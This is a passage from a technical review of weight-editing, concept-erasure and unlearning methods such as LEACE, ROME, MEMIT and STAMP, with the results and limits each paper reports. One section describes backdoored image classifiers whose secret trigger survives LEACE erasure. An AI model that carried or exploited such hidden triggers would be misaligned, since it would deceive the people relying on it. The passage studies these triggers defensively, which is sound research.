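For a matrix W that reads from the stream, W(I − qqᵀ)h = W(h − qqᵀh), so editing the matrix has the same effect as editing the activation at that matrix's input alone. An editor could treat every reader this way: the query, key and value matrices, the first MLP matrix of each layer, and U. The output would then depend only slightly on the component along q, because each layer first divides the stream by its overall size, which still includes that component. But the stream would still contain the component, and a probe could read it as easily as before. Editing all the readers therefore supports a claim about the model's output, but not about its hidden states. Editing all the matrices that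 write to the stream also removes the component along q from the hidden states, though other directions may still carry the concept.

Projecting a direction out of a weight matrix W on the left, (I − vvᵀ)W, usually gives a different result from projecting one out on the right, W(I − qqᵀ). For a down-projection, v is a direction in the residual stream, while q is a pattern of neuron activations. If q picks out a single neuron, the right-hand edit sets that neuron's column to zero, which is the crude edit that badly damaged GPT-J's other memorised addresses. The two edits are the same only if v and q are matching left and right singular vectors of W, with Wq = σv and Wᵀv = σq, or if neither edit changes W.

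Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives how a read-side edit to an attention head's output matrix W changes the residual stream. If a is the head's activation and q is the direction projected out, the edit removes exactly one term, (Wq)(qᵀa), from the head's output. Anything that other heads write along Wq stays. The derivation doesn't cover later parts of the network, which receive a changed input and may respond differently. In small transformers trained on synthetic tasks, Khemais found that a theory ignoring this response predicted the edited network's behaviour less accurately when the response was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 edits.

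### Repeated projection and mean projection

The choice of direction matters because a classifier's weights may not point along the difference between class means. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and average zero, and two equally common classes have means that differ by δ = (1, 0). Over all the data, the coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but a classifier can use it to cancel noise in the first. The best least-squares classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −1), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states.

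Projecting out the classifier's direction changes the difference between the means from (1, 0) to (½, ½). The difference is shorter but not zero, so a new classifier can still partly separate the classes. To address this, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, projects out its weight vector, and repeats this on what remains until the classifiers fail or it reaches a set number of rounds. In this example, the second round would remove the only remaining dimension.

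Mean projection removes δ, the difference between the class means. This makes the class means equal after one step and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. With more than two classes, it removes one direction per class, from the mean of all other examples to the mean of that class. These directions are linearly dependent, so the method removes at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes.

### LEACE and its guarantee

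Equal means turn out to be exactly what is needed to defeat linear probes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, write the label as a list z with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. They prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- every class has the same mean hidden state;
- every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every entry of z, so the cross-covariance matrix Σ_hz is zero;
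- no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss function one uses.

The paper calls this condition linear guardedness. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class mean. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. If all class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so a constant predictor with that output would do at least as well. Conversely, the paper shows that if any class mean differs from the others, changing the weights slightly away from zero can lower the cross-entropy loss.

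A linear map P achieves guardedness exactly when PΣ_hz = 0. Mean projection meets this condition, and so do many other maps. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the hidden states least, in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(h) = h − S⁺ΠS(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, and S, the pseudoinverse of Σ^{1/2}, is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of SΣ_hz. LEACE centres and whitens the hidden state, finds the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it.

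With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · wᵀ(h − μ) / (wᵀδ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

LEACE thus measures how far h extends along the classifier's direction, but subtracts along the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, it turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂, h₂), whereas mean projection gives (0, h₂). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which reduces the mean squared change from 2 to 1. A probe could learn the same amount from either result, but the smaller change helps the rest of the model, whose weights are suited to vectors like the originals. Since r is a linear map plus a constant, an editor can also build it into the next matrix and its bias, as a read-side weight edit.

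Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then only guess the gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also applied LEACE at every layer of larger models, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit each layer's eraser to activations already edited at earlier layers, because those edits change what the layer receives and an eraser fitted to the unedited model might miss something. When they scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. The loss reached 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that also guarantees equal means but ignores correlations between coordinates. On Pythia-6.9B, even LEACE raised the loss to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 one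 would get from word frequencies alone. But parts of speech matter to nearly every prediction, so we can infer little from these results about how much removing a narrow fact would harm a model.

### What each method costs

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares the three methods on BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting words. The test is meaningless if the erasure also destroys other information. BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure.

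| Property erased | Classes | Directions, INLP | Directions, mean projection or LEACE | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after mean projection | Accuracy after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations | 41 | 779 | 41 | 8.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 45 | 765 | 45 | 14.6% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 12 | 240 | 12 | 73.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

INLP removed 779 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions because many of the directions overlap. To erase syntactic relations, INLP removed 629 of the 739 independent dimensions in the test data, as measured by matrix rank, while LEACE removed 31. Removing 779 random directions lowered accuracy to 4.7%, further than INLP did, so the drop after INLP doesn't show that BERT relies on syntactic relations. Removing 41 random directions left accuracy at about 94%, so the drops after mean projection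 and LEACE do suggest that BERT relies on them.

As a further check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues put the correct labels back into the edited representations and retrained the prediction layer. For syntactic relations, accuracy recovered to nearly 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, which had evidently removed other useful information. The figures come from single runs, but the gap between INLP and the other two methods is large. Mean projection and LEACE differ much less, and the researchers recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute.

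### What equal means leave behind

Suppose that, along one direction of the hidden state, Norwegian novelists have the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Italian novelists have 3 or −3 with equal probability. Both groups average zero, so the cross-covariance and Π are zero, and LEACE returns every hidden state unchanged. Logistic regression fitted to this data gives every novelist a 50% probability of being Norwegian. But a probe that squares the value and checks whether the result exceeds 4 identifies every novelist's nationality correctly.

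Even a linear rule can do better than guessing here. Labelling every value above 2 Italian and all others Norwegian gets all the Norwegians and half the Italians right, an accuracy of 75%. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns convex losses, such as the one logistic regression minimises, and accuracy is not a convex loss. The usual way of training a linear probe would not find this rule, but an attacker could search for it directly.

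The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) estimates that on new data the squared difference between the class means, after whitening, is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. A logistic-regression probe tested on the fitting data will score at chance by construction, so the test provides no evidence about new data. In the BERT comparison, linear probes on held-out text scored 14.3% on syntactic relations after LEACE, slightly above the 11.4% from always guessing the most common relation.

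Someone who already knows a related fact can sometimes still recover information about an erased concept. Suppose LEACE erases gender from a model's hidden states for biographies in which most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. The covariance between hidden states and gender is the sum of a part due to differences between professions and a part due to differences within them. LEACE makes this sum zero. If the hidden states still linearly distinguish nurses from surgeons, the part between professions is not zero, so the part within them must cancel it. A linear probe can therefore still predict gender better than guessing within at least one profession. He et al. prove this for any eraser that equalises the overall class means, whenever the two labels are associated and the label that wasn't erased stays linearly readable.

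The BERT biographies may be an example of this effect. After LEACE, the difference between how often a classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations. Tests of the effect by He and colleagues used only image models, with photographs of faces and chest X-rays. In the X-ray test, they erased whether a patient had a chest tube, which is much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. An attack on the erased representations could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though it did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest that the erasure had worked. Their variant of LEACE instead equalises the means within each diagnosis. It removes at most two dimensions and deliberately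 leaves the overall association in place.

### Erasing what a nonlinear probe can read

A concept may have nonlinear traces along hundreds of axes, so removing one axis may not erase it. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) looked for a projection that makes the entire distributions of two classes match, including their spreads and shapes. The editor chooses how many dimensions to keep. They tested the method on BERT's representations of biographies. Before erasure, a small neural network predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions lowered gender accuracy to 55.9%, but it also lowered occupation accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 dimensions lowered both to 54.1%. By comparison, LEACE removes one dimension to stop linear probes from predicting gender. Saillenfest and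 Lemberger got their best results by applying an orthogonal version of LEACE first, because matching the distributions alone did not fully remove strong linear signals.

How complete such an erasure looks depends on the probes used to test it. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested an earlier nonlinear eraser, KRaM, and measured gender accuracy within three points of chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested KRaM and four other methods, including INLP but not LEACE, with several kinds of nonlinear probe and kept the best score. On biographies and tweets represented by BERT, even the most thorough of the five methods left probe accuracy for gender or race 8 to 14 points above chance. Implementations differ between the papers, but chance accuracy on a single probe is weak evidence of erasure.

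Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, did bring the probes close to chance. It trains a series of small networks to minimise a measure of statistical dependence that can detect nonlinear relationships. Accuracy on occupation fell only slightly when the method was applied to representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, with occupation labels to show which information to keep. The large accuracy losses from earlier methods are therefore not always inherent in the data. But Obliviator produces a new representation for a separate classifier. The next layer of a language model could not simply take it as input, so the method does not directly solve the problem of editing a model from inside.

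In principle, perfect erasure could remove very little information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines it as zero mutual information between the edited representation and the concept A, so that no probe can learn anything about A. The edited representation can then keep at most H(X|A) bits about the original X, which is the uncertainty left in X once A is known. The paper assumes that the classes never share a representation, so X determines A and this limit equals H(X) − H(A). For a concept with two values, H(A) is at most one bit, so an eraser that reached the limit would lose at most one bit, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection discards more than 600 dimensions. However, the bound assumes a finite set of possible representations, allows edits far more flexible than a projection, and may not be attainable for a given dataset.

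Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept so that no nonlinear probe can recover it, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They reason that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, a hidden state might contain the concept in encrypted form, and an editor who could not decrypt it would not know what to remove. No one has shown that trained language models encrypt concepts this way, so the conjecture is more relevant to what erasure methods can guarantee than to how they will perform on ordinary models.

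### Projection through a whole network

Representations pass from one linear map to another, so an edit at one depth may miss what other depths contain. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) therefore introduces DAMP, a method that edits an image classifier at several depths to remove a class, for example cats from a model that recognises ten kinds of object.

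DAMP divides the network into five stages. At each stage, it computes the mean representation of every class. It then takes the mean for cat, the class to be removed, and subtracts its projection onto the span of the other classes' means. The remainder, scaled to length one, is the direction q. A read-side edit then replaces the next weight matrix W with W(I − αqqᵀ). Since q is perpendicular to the other classes' means, the edit does not change W's output for them. With α = 1, the cat mean would produce the same output as a linear combination of the other classes' means.

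The strength α is the product of two factors. The first is 2a − 1, with a minimum of zero, where a is the accuracy of a probe that separates cats from other classes. The second is the stage number divided by five, so DAMP edits early layers less strongly because they detect edges and textures that all classes share. At stage three with 90% accuracy, α is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Hatami and colleagues tested DAMP on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, using DAMP to forget one of ten classes cut accuracy on that class from 75.6% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was 86.2%, against 86.0% for a network retrained without the class. But blocking the class at the output achieved zero and 86.8%, so these scores do not establish whether the network has changed internally. The researchers therefore also compared distances between classes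 in the hidden layers, and found that DAMP came closer to the retrained network than the other methods did. DAMP did much worse in one test, in which a small network had to forget ten of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 34.7%, compared with 54.7% after retraining.

DAMP makes its strongest edit to the final classification matrix, which doesn't change the features entering that matrix. Only the weaker edits before it can remove anything from those features. The method also represents each class by its mean, so, like LEACE, it misses differences in spread or shape between classes. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several directions per class. They did not test language models.

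### When erasing the concept leaves the behaviour

In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) used LEACE to remove a target linear signal from image classifiers, but their output barely changed. This is the reverse of a model that stops giving an answer still recoverable from its hidden states. Yu trained the classifiers with a backdoor, so that they assigned any picture containing a secret trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, to a class the attacker had chosen. Yu then fitted LEACE on the network's final features for matched pictures with and without the trigger, to erase the distinction between them. Across four kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time before the edit and 99.2% afterwards.

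Projection can lower the logit of the attacker's class without changing the prediction. Suppose a triggered picture gives the attacker's class a logit of 10 and the best other class 2. If projection lowers the first by 4 and raises the second by 1, the attacker's class still leads by 6 to 3. The prediction flips only if the fall in the first logit plus the rise in the second exceeds the original lead. Yu tested this condition with a related edit, which projects out the main singular direction of the differences between triggered and clean features. Over 12 combinations of trigger and training run, the average amount by which the combined logit change fell short of the lead had a correlation of −0.98 with the fraction of predictions that flipped.

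The editor did find the relevant direction. For every trigger, the main direction was almost parallel to the attacker's class in the final weight matrix, with a cosine between 0.93 and 0.97. The model also uses this direction to recognise normal pictures of that class, so a small edit leaves the attack working and a large one destroys the model's ability to recognise the class. An edit modelled on DAMP, applied only to the final matrix, also had almost no effect on the attack, although DAMP's strength rule was designed for a different task, removing a whole class.

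Yu's experiments used image classifiers, and a planted trigger differs from a fact learned in ordinary training. But someone editing a language model could make a similar mistake by using LEACE to erase the difference between prompts about Orla Venn and prompts about other novelists. A linear probe might then fail to identify the prompts about her, even though the model still assigns "Bergen" the highest logit after every question about her home town.

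## Closed-form edits to the memory in MLP layers

Another family of methods edits the link between a subject and an answer, such as Orla Venn and "Bergen", whereas REVS targets a token and LEACE targets a concept. These methods treat the down-projection W of an MLP as a memory. The key k is the list of neuron activations, and the value Wk is the layer's output. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention heads. If Venn's key returns a value that leads to "Bergen", an editor can look for a new W that returns a different value for her key and nearly the same values as before for all other keys.

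The key is the whole pattern of activations, so two facts can use the same neurons and still have different keys. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different keys over the same two neurons.

### The least-squares edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces one fact with another. To decide where to edit, they ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, added random noise to the subject's embeddings, and then tested which parts of the network made the correct answer more likely again when restored to their original state. On average, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points of that loss, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. ROME therefore edits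 the MLP down-projection in one middle layer.

To change several facts at once, an editor puts their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the desired values in V₁. The keys to preserve go into K₀. The edit Δ should then minimise

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The first term measures how far the new values are from the desired ones, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs the old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

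Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

Nobody has a complete list of the knowledge stored in a model, but the formula requires only the matrix C = K₀K₀ᵀ, which researchers can estimate by running ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, through the model.

For a single fact, K₁ is one column k and R is one column r, so the formula becomes

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k.

A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, so changing one fact takes a rank-one edit, and changing n facts takes an edit of rank at most n. The least-squares edit moves the value for k by s/(1 + s) of the intended change r. ROME sets the new value exactly, so it divides by s instead of 1 + s. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the objectives of ROME and its successor MEMIT, which uses the least-squares form to edit many facts together.

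Any other key k′ also gets a share of the change, equal to kᵀC⁻¹k′/s under ROME. Suppose that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and that Venn's key k is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (¼, 1) and s = 5/4, so a key (x, y) gets 0.2x + 0.8y times r. Venn's key gets the full change, (1, 0) gets a fifth of it, and (0, 1) gets four-fifths. The share is smaller for (1, 0) because ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily, and the edit is designed to change outputs less along it.

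Only this last step is closed-form. ROME computes the key by averaging the activations at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random prefixes. It finds the value by gradient descent, looking for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer while keeping its predictions after "Orla Venn is a" close to the originals. On 10,000 questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tested reworded questions and unrelated facts.

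MEMIT spreads the change over several consecutive layers. It calculates the total change needed at the last of these layers, then edits them in order. With three layers left, the first supplies a third of the remaining change, the second supplies half of what is then left, and the last supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys as it goes because each edit alters the inputs to later layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that it handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier approaches.

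Small disturbances to other facts add up when an editor makes one edit after another. To prevent this, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) projects each edit into the null space of the preserved keys K₀, the directions that those keys do not use. It builds the projection P from the directions with the smallest singular values in an SVD of K₀K₀ᵀ. If PK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the preserved values do not change. For one fact with no earlier edits, the solution reduces to r(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + ‖Pk‖²). The edit therefore uses only the part of Venn's key that lies outside the directions the preserved keys use. If there is no such part, Pk is zero and the edit does nothing.

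The singular values are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats anything up to 0.01 as zero, and preservation is only approximate. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for testing edits, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9% and MEMIT's was 65.7%. On reworded prompts the rates were 94.2% and 64.7%. The score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged was 89.5 before any edits, and fell to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT. The projection evidently helps, but its guarantee does not cover every fact an editor would want to keep.

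### Washing out a large set of facts

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all need a new value to replace the old one. For erasure, this is usually one that makes the model produce its end-of-text token. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, object that this adds new associations to a memory of limited capacity, when the aim is to delete old ones. Their method, LAW, uses no replacement answer.

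One might try to delete a fact by fitting W again to all the other keys and values. This would require the values that pre-training was implicitly fitting, which nobody has. Using the model's current outputs in their place achieves nothing, because W already fits those perfectly and the best edit is Δ = 0. LAW instead looks for the edit that disturbs the unwanted values most, within a limit on how much it disturbs everything else:

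maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² ≤ β‖K‖².

The columns of K_w are the keys of the facts that LAW tries to remove. For "ChatGPT is developed by OpenAI", the key is the activation at "by". K stands for all keys, and LAW estimates KKᵀ from 100,000 texts, as MEMIT does. LAW changes the down-projection in each of several layers. Before editing each layer, it checks which of the target facts the model still gets right and tries to remove only those.

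LAW solves this problem by numerical optimisation, starting from MEMIT's end-of-text edit. With the same β, GPT-2 XL still recalled 88% of the zsRE facts when the optimisation started from small random numbers, but only 0.1% when it started from MEMIT's edit. A possible reason is that the exact maximum concentrates the whole edit on the single key direction that is strongest in K_w relative to K, which normally makes Δ a rank-one matrix. Such an edit would badly disturb some of the facts and barely affect the rest. LAW probably works because it starts with an edit that already covers all the facts and stops short of the maximum.

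For their largest test, Wang and colleagues drew 332,036 facts from Wikipedia data, of which GPT-J-6B knew 40,182. The model still answered correctly for 13.9% of those after LAW, compared with 25.4% after MEMIT. LAW lowered its average score on three general benchmarks from 65.6% to 63.9%, while most of the gradient-based methods they tried at this scale severely damaged the model. GPT-2 XL completed "Magnus Carlsen, who holds a citizenship from" with "Denmark" after LAW, but still with "Norway" after MEMIT.

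Wang and colleagues also tested reworded prompts. On CounterFact, they kept only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, so its accuracy on the original prompts was 100% before the edit. Afterwards it was between 3% and 9% (the paper gives two different figures). On reworded prompts, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 14.9%, nearly a third of its earlier level. On zsRE, rewording recovered almost nothing. Scores on neighbouring facts changed little, but they were so low before the edit that the test could hardly have detected damage.

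### Remapping outputs by multiplication

A value that leads to the end-of-text token can still have a component pointing towards the old answer. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the new values to be perpendicular to the old ones. It also multiplies the down-projection W by a matrix D to give DW, instead of adding an update to W.

The inputs are the keys K_f of the facts to forget, their current values M_f = WK_f, a neutral target M_n such as the value for the end-of-text token, and keys K₀ from 100,000 encyclopedia entries. Let P be the projection that removes every direction spanned by M_f. Lin and colleagues give a long closed-form solution for D, but substituting WK₀ for the preserved values simplifies it to

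D = P + PM_nM_fᵀG⁻¹, where G = W(K₀K₀ᵀ + K_fK_fᵀ + I)Wᵀ.

P removes the old value directions from all of the layer's output. The other term adds the neutral value when the layer's original output resembles one of the old values. For n facts, each term changes W by a matrix of rank at most n, so erasing one fact changes W by a matrix of rank at most two.

This edit acts on values, so the editor doesn't need to have listed the right keys. It also applies to a reworded question that leads the layer to the same value. But it removes those directions from facts the editor wants to keep as well. Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states have 3,072 dimensions, so forgetting 1,000 facts could delete almost a third of the directions in which an edited layer can write. When Lin and colleagues raised the number of forgotten facts from 10 to 1,000, accuracy on neighbouring CounterFact facts fell from 20.6% to 12.2%,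 and perplexity rose from 13.1 to 14.3.

A variant proposed for larger forget sets adds a matrix to W, keeps that matrix in the null space of K₀ as AlphaEdit does, and only penalises overlap with the old values. It also has an exact solution, but computing that solution would mean inverting a matrix with millions of rows, so the variant uses gradient descent.

How well the closed-form version works depends heavily on the dataset. The main score is the average probability of the original answer. When the method was applied to 50 CounterFact facts in Qwen-3-4B, the score fell from 14.4% to zero, and from 14.1% to 2.2% on reworded prompts. On zsRE, it fell only from 30.6% to 25.4%, and rewording made no real difference. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, the score for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 39.1% to 34.0% at the hardest of three levels. The zsRE and RWKU results are hard to reconcile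 with the paper's description of removal as complete.

An ablation on zsRE omitted the neutral target, which reduces D to P, a write-side projection. With this edit in three layers, Llama-3.2-3B still gave the original answers an average probability of 30.0%, compared with about 34% for the unedited model on a larger sample. Deleting the old value directions from those layers therefore removed little of the knowledge. The choice of layers may partly explain this. Noise tests like those used for ROME pointed to early layers for the subject's last token, but editing them damaged the Llama models too much, so Lin and colleagues edited middle layers instead.

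They also plotted MLP outputs in two dimensions and found that the edited outputs formed a separate cluster from the originals. A probe might still be able to read the answer from the edited outputs despite this shift.

### Refitting a layer to a refusal

*RePAIR* (Rachapudi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let people tell a chatbot to forget something during a conversation. One model detects such requests, another writes the code for an edit called STAMP, and running that code changes the chatbot's weights.

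STAMP collects the inputs to one layer's MLP for the material to forget, some material to retain, and a set of refusal prompts such as "I don't know". It subtracts the average MLP output on the forget material from the average on refusals, which gives a steering vector. The desired output is the current output plus this vector for the forget material, and the current output for everything else. With the inputs as the rows of X and the desired outputs as the rows of O′, the new matrix is

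W_new = X⁺O′, where X⁺ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The small number λ keeps the inversion stable. STAMP inverts a matrix of activations, whereas REVS inverts the unembedding matrix U. STAMP does not use the vocabulary, so the shortfall cₜ does not arise. STAMP's accuracy depends on how well the sample in X covers the inputs the layer later receives.

Write the desired outputs as O′ = XW + E, where E contains the steering vector in the forget rows and zeros elsewhere. Ignoring λ,

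W_new = X⁺XW + X⁺E.

The matrix X⁺X projects onto the directions that occur in the sample. If X has fewer rows than columns, some directions don't occur, and the new matrix maps them to zero. Rebuilding a neuron through a truncated inverse of U causes the same kind of loss. Adding X⁺E to the old W would avoid this loss.

The low-rank variant, STAMP-LR, approximates X by a product AB of two thin matrices of rank r. This reduces the inversion from about d³ operations to r³ + r²d, where d is the number of input dimensions, but it also limits W_new to rank r. Results on invented personal profiles fit this account. The overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten profiles was zero at every rank from 8 to 128, while the overlap with the profiles it should retain fell from 0.88 at rank 128 to 0.72 at rank 8. The paper's text says that forgetting is incomplete below rank 64, but its table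 contradicts this. The derivation also treats the MLP as a single linear map, although Llama-3-8B's MLP has three matrices and a nonlinear function, and STAMP changes all three matrices.

On biosecurity questions from WMDP with free-form answers, STAMP cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the forget set from 75.3% to zero. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 78.5% to 70.1% with STAMP and to 73.3% with STAMP-LR. Rachapudi and colleagues trained a reference model without the forget set but did not report its accuracy on that set. A model that had never seen the questions would probably get a few right, so a score of zero looks more like consistent refusal than missing knowledge.

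In another test, the model had to forget a single question. STAMP succeeded, and six training-based methods failed completely. However, STAMP and STAMP-LR each had the same retained accuracy and perplexity, to two decimal places, as when forgetting 500 questions. That would be a strange coincidence, so I would want to see the test repeated before relying on it.

### Subtracting a whole skill

Lizzo and Heck (2025) try to remove skills, such as solving maths word problems, from Llama-2-70B. Their method, UNLEARN, edits attention matrices rather than the MLP memory. It needs training to identify what to remove but, like the other methods, ends with a calculated change to the weights.

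It begins with a copy of the model whose weights are all random. It trains the first layer on the task, with each attention matrix restricted to a product of two thin matrices of rank 16, then freezes that layer and moves on to the next. The result is a low-rank matrix T for every attention matrix W. To protect a related task, UNLEARN obtains a matrix Tₒ for that task in the same way and takes the SVD of both. From each singular vector of T, it subtracts the projections onto the singular vectors of Tₒ, and then rebuilds T from what is left. Call the result T′. The new weights are

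W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T.

With α = 0, UNLEARN subtracts everything it found for the task. With α = 1, it subtracts only the part that the related task does not share. Lizzo and Heck removed GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, while trying to keep plain arithmetic:

| | GSM8K | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 48.3% | 99.1% |
| α = 0 | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| α = 0.75 | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| α = 1 | 8.7% | 95.6% |

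With α = 0, scores on five unrelated benchmarks fell by less than 3%. In another test, removing NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, cut its score from 77.8% to 13.5% and lowered the score on NaturalQuestions, a related benchmark, from 68.0% to 62.8%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the target task, lowered the NaturalQuestions score to 41.5%. The method failed to remove arithmetic while preserving GSM8K, a set of math word problems. With α = 0, the arithmetic score fell to 2.8% and the GSM8K score to 8.7%, and with α = 1 the model still got 82.5% of the arithmetic right. Word problems require arithmetic, so the two skills may overlap too much to separate.

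It isn't obvious why the subtraction works. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with unrelated coordinates for their hidden states, so there is no clear reason for a T learned in one to line up with a W from another. Unlike projection, subtraction can also leave part of W's contribution along a direction in place. If W contributes 3 along some direction and T contributes 1, the edited matrix still contributes 2. The selective drops in the scores suggest that T captures something specific to the task, but Lizzo and Heck did not compare it with random matrices of the same size and rank. They leave the removal of individual facts to future work.

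### What a new value guarantees

The four methods built for erasure have had uneven testing:

| Method | Reworded prompts | Related facts or skills | Hidden states | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ZeroUnlearn | Yes | Yes | Plot of MLP outputs only | No |
| STAMP | No | Retained half of each dataset | No | No |
| UNLEARN | No | Yes | No | No |

Nearly all the evidence in the four papers is about suppression. None of them reports training a probe on the edited model's hidden states, or fine-tuning the edited model to see whether the knowledge came back.

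The least-squares formula guarantees that the edited layer returns the new values for the keys in K₁, exactly under ROME and approximately under MEMIT. In the earlier example, a key (x, y) received 0.2x + 0.8y of the change, so the key (4, −1) receives none. If a different question about Venn produces that key, and its value also leads to "Bergen", the edit does not change the answer.

Reversing a fact can produce such a key. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that an editor must treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate associations. ROME and MEMIT take their keys from the subject's name, so after an edit to Venn's key, a prompt with a different subject, like "The novelist who grew up in Bergen is", may still produce her name.

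ZeroUnlearn's projection covers every key, but only in the layers it edits and only along the old value directions. The same fact might still reach the output along another direction or from an unedited layer, and edited models do sometimes revert to old facts. The equation for W has no term for attention heads or other MLPs that also supply "Bergen".

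## Knowledge left in layers and components the edit did not touch

Every component adds to the same residual stream, so after an edit removes one MLP's contribution to "Bergen", the attention heads and other MLPs may still contribute enough for the model to give the same answer.

Editors try to avoid leaving knowledge in untouched components by first finding the components that matter. ROME finds them by restoring internal values in a run with a corrupted prompt, a form of activation patching, which copies a value from one run into another. Khemais proves that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between two prompts, whereas the effect of deleting it depends on its contribution to one prompt.

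Suppose two components each favour "Bergen" by 0.5 logits on a prompt about Orla Venn, and each favour "Turin" by 1 on a prompt about an Italian novelist. "Bergen" leads by 1 on Venn's prompt. Copying in either component's output from the Italian prompt changes that lead to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the answer flips to "Turin". Deleting the same component leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer is still "Bergen". Patching therefore makes each component look decisive, even though the model can answer without it. If an editor finds one of them by patching and then erases it, the other will still produce the answer.

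### Later layers that compensate

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues deleted an attention layer from a language model and found that later layers changed their behaviour and partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, and later researchers call it self-repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensation is present all along, rather than coming from backup components that switch on when another one fails.

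In one study, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the core's signal on a scale λ, where λ = 1 is its normal value and λ = −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Setting a neuron to zero, the usual way to delete it, corresponds to a value of λ that depends on the prompt.

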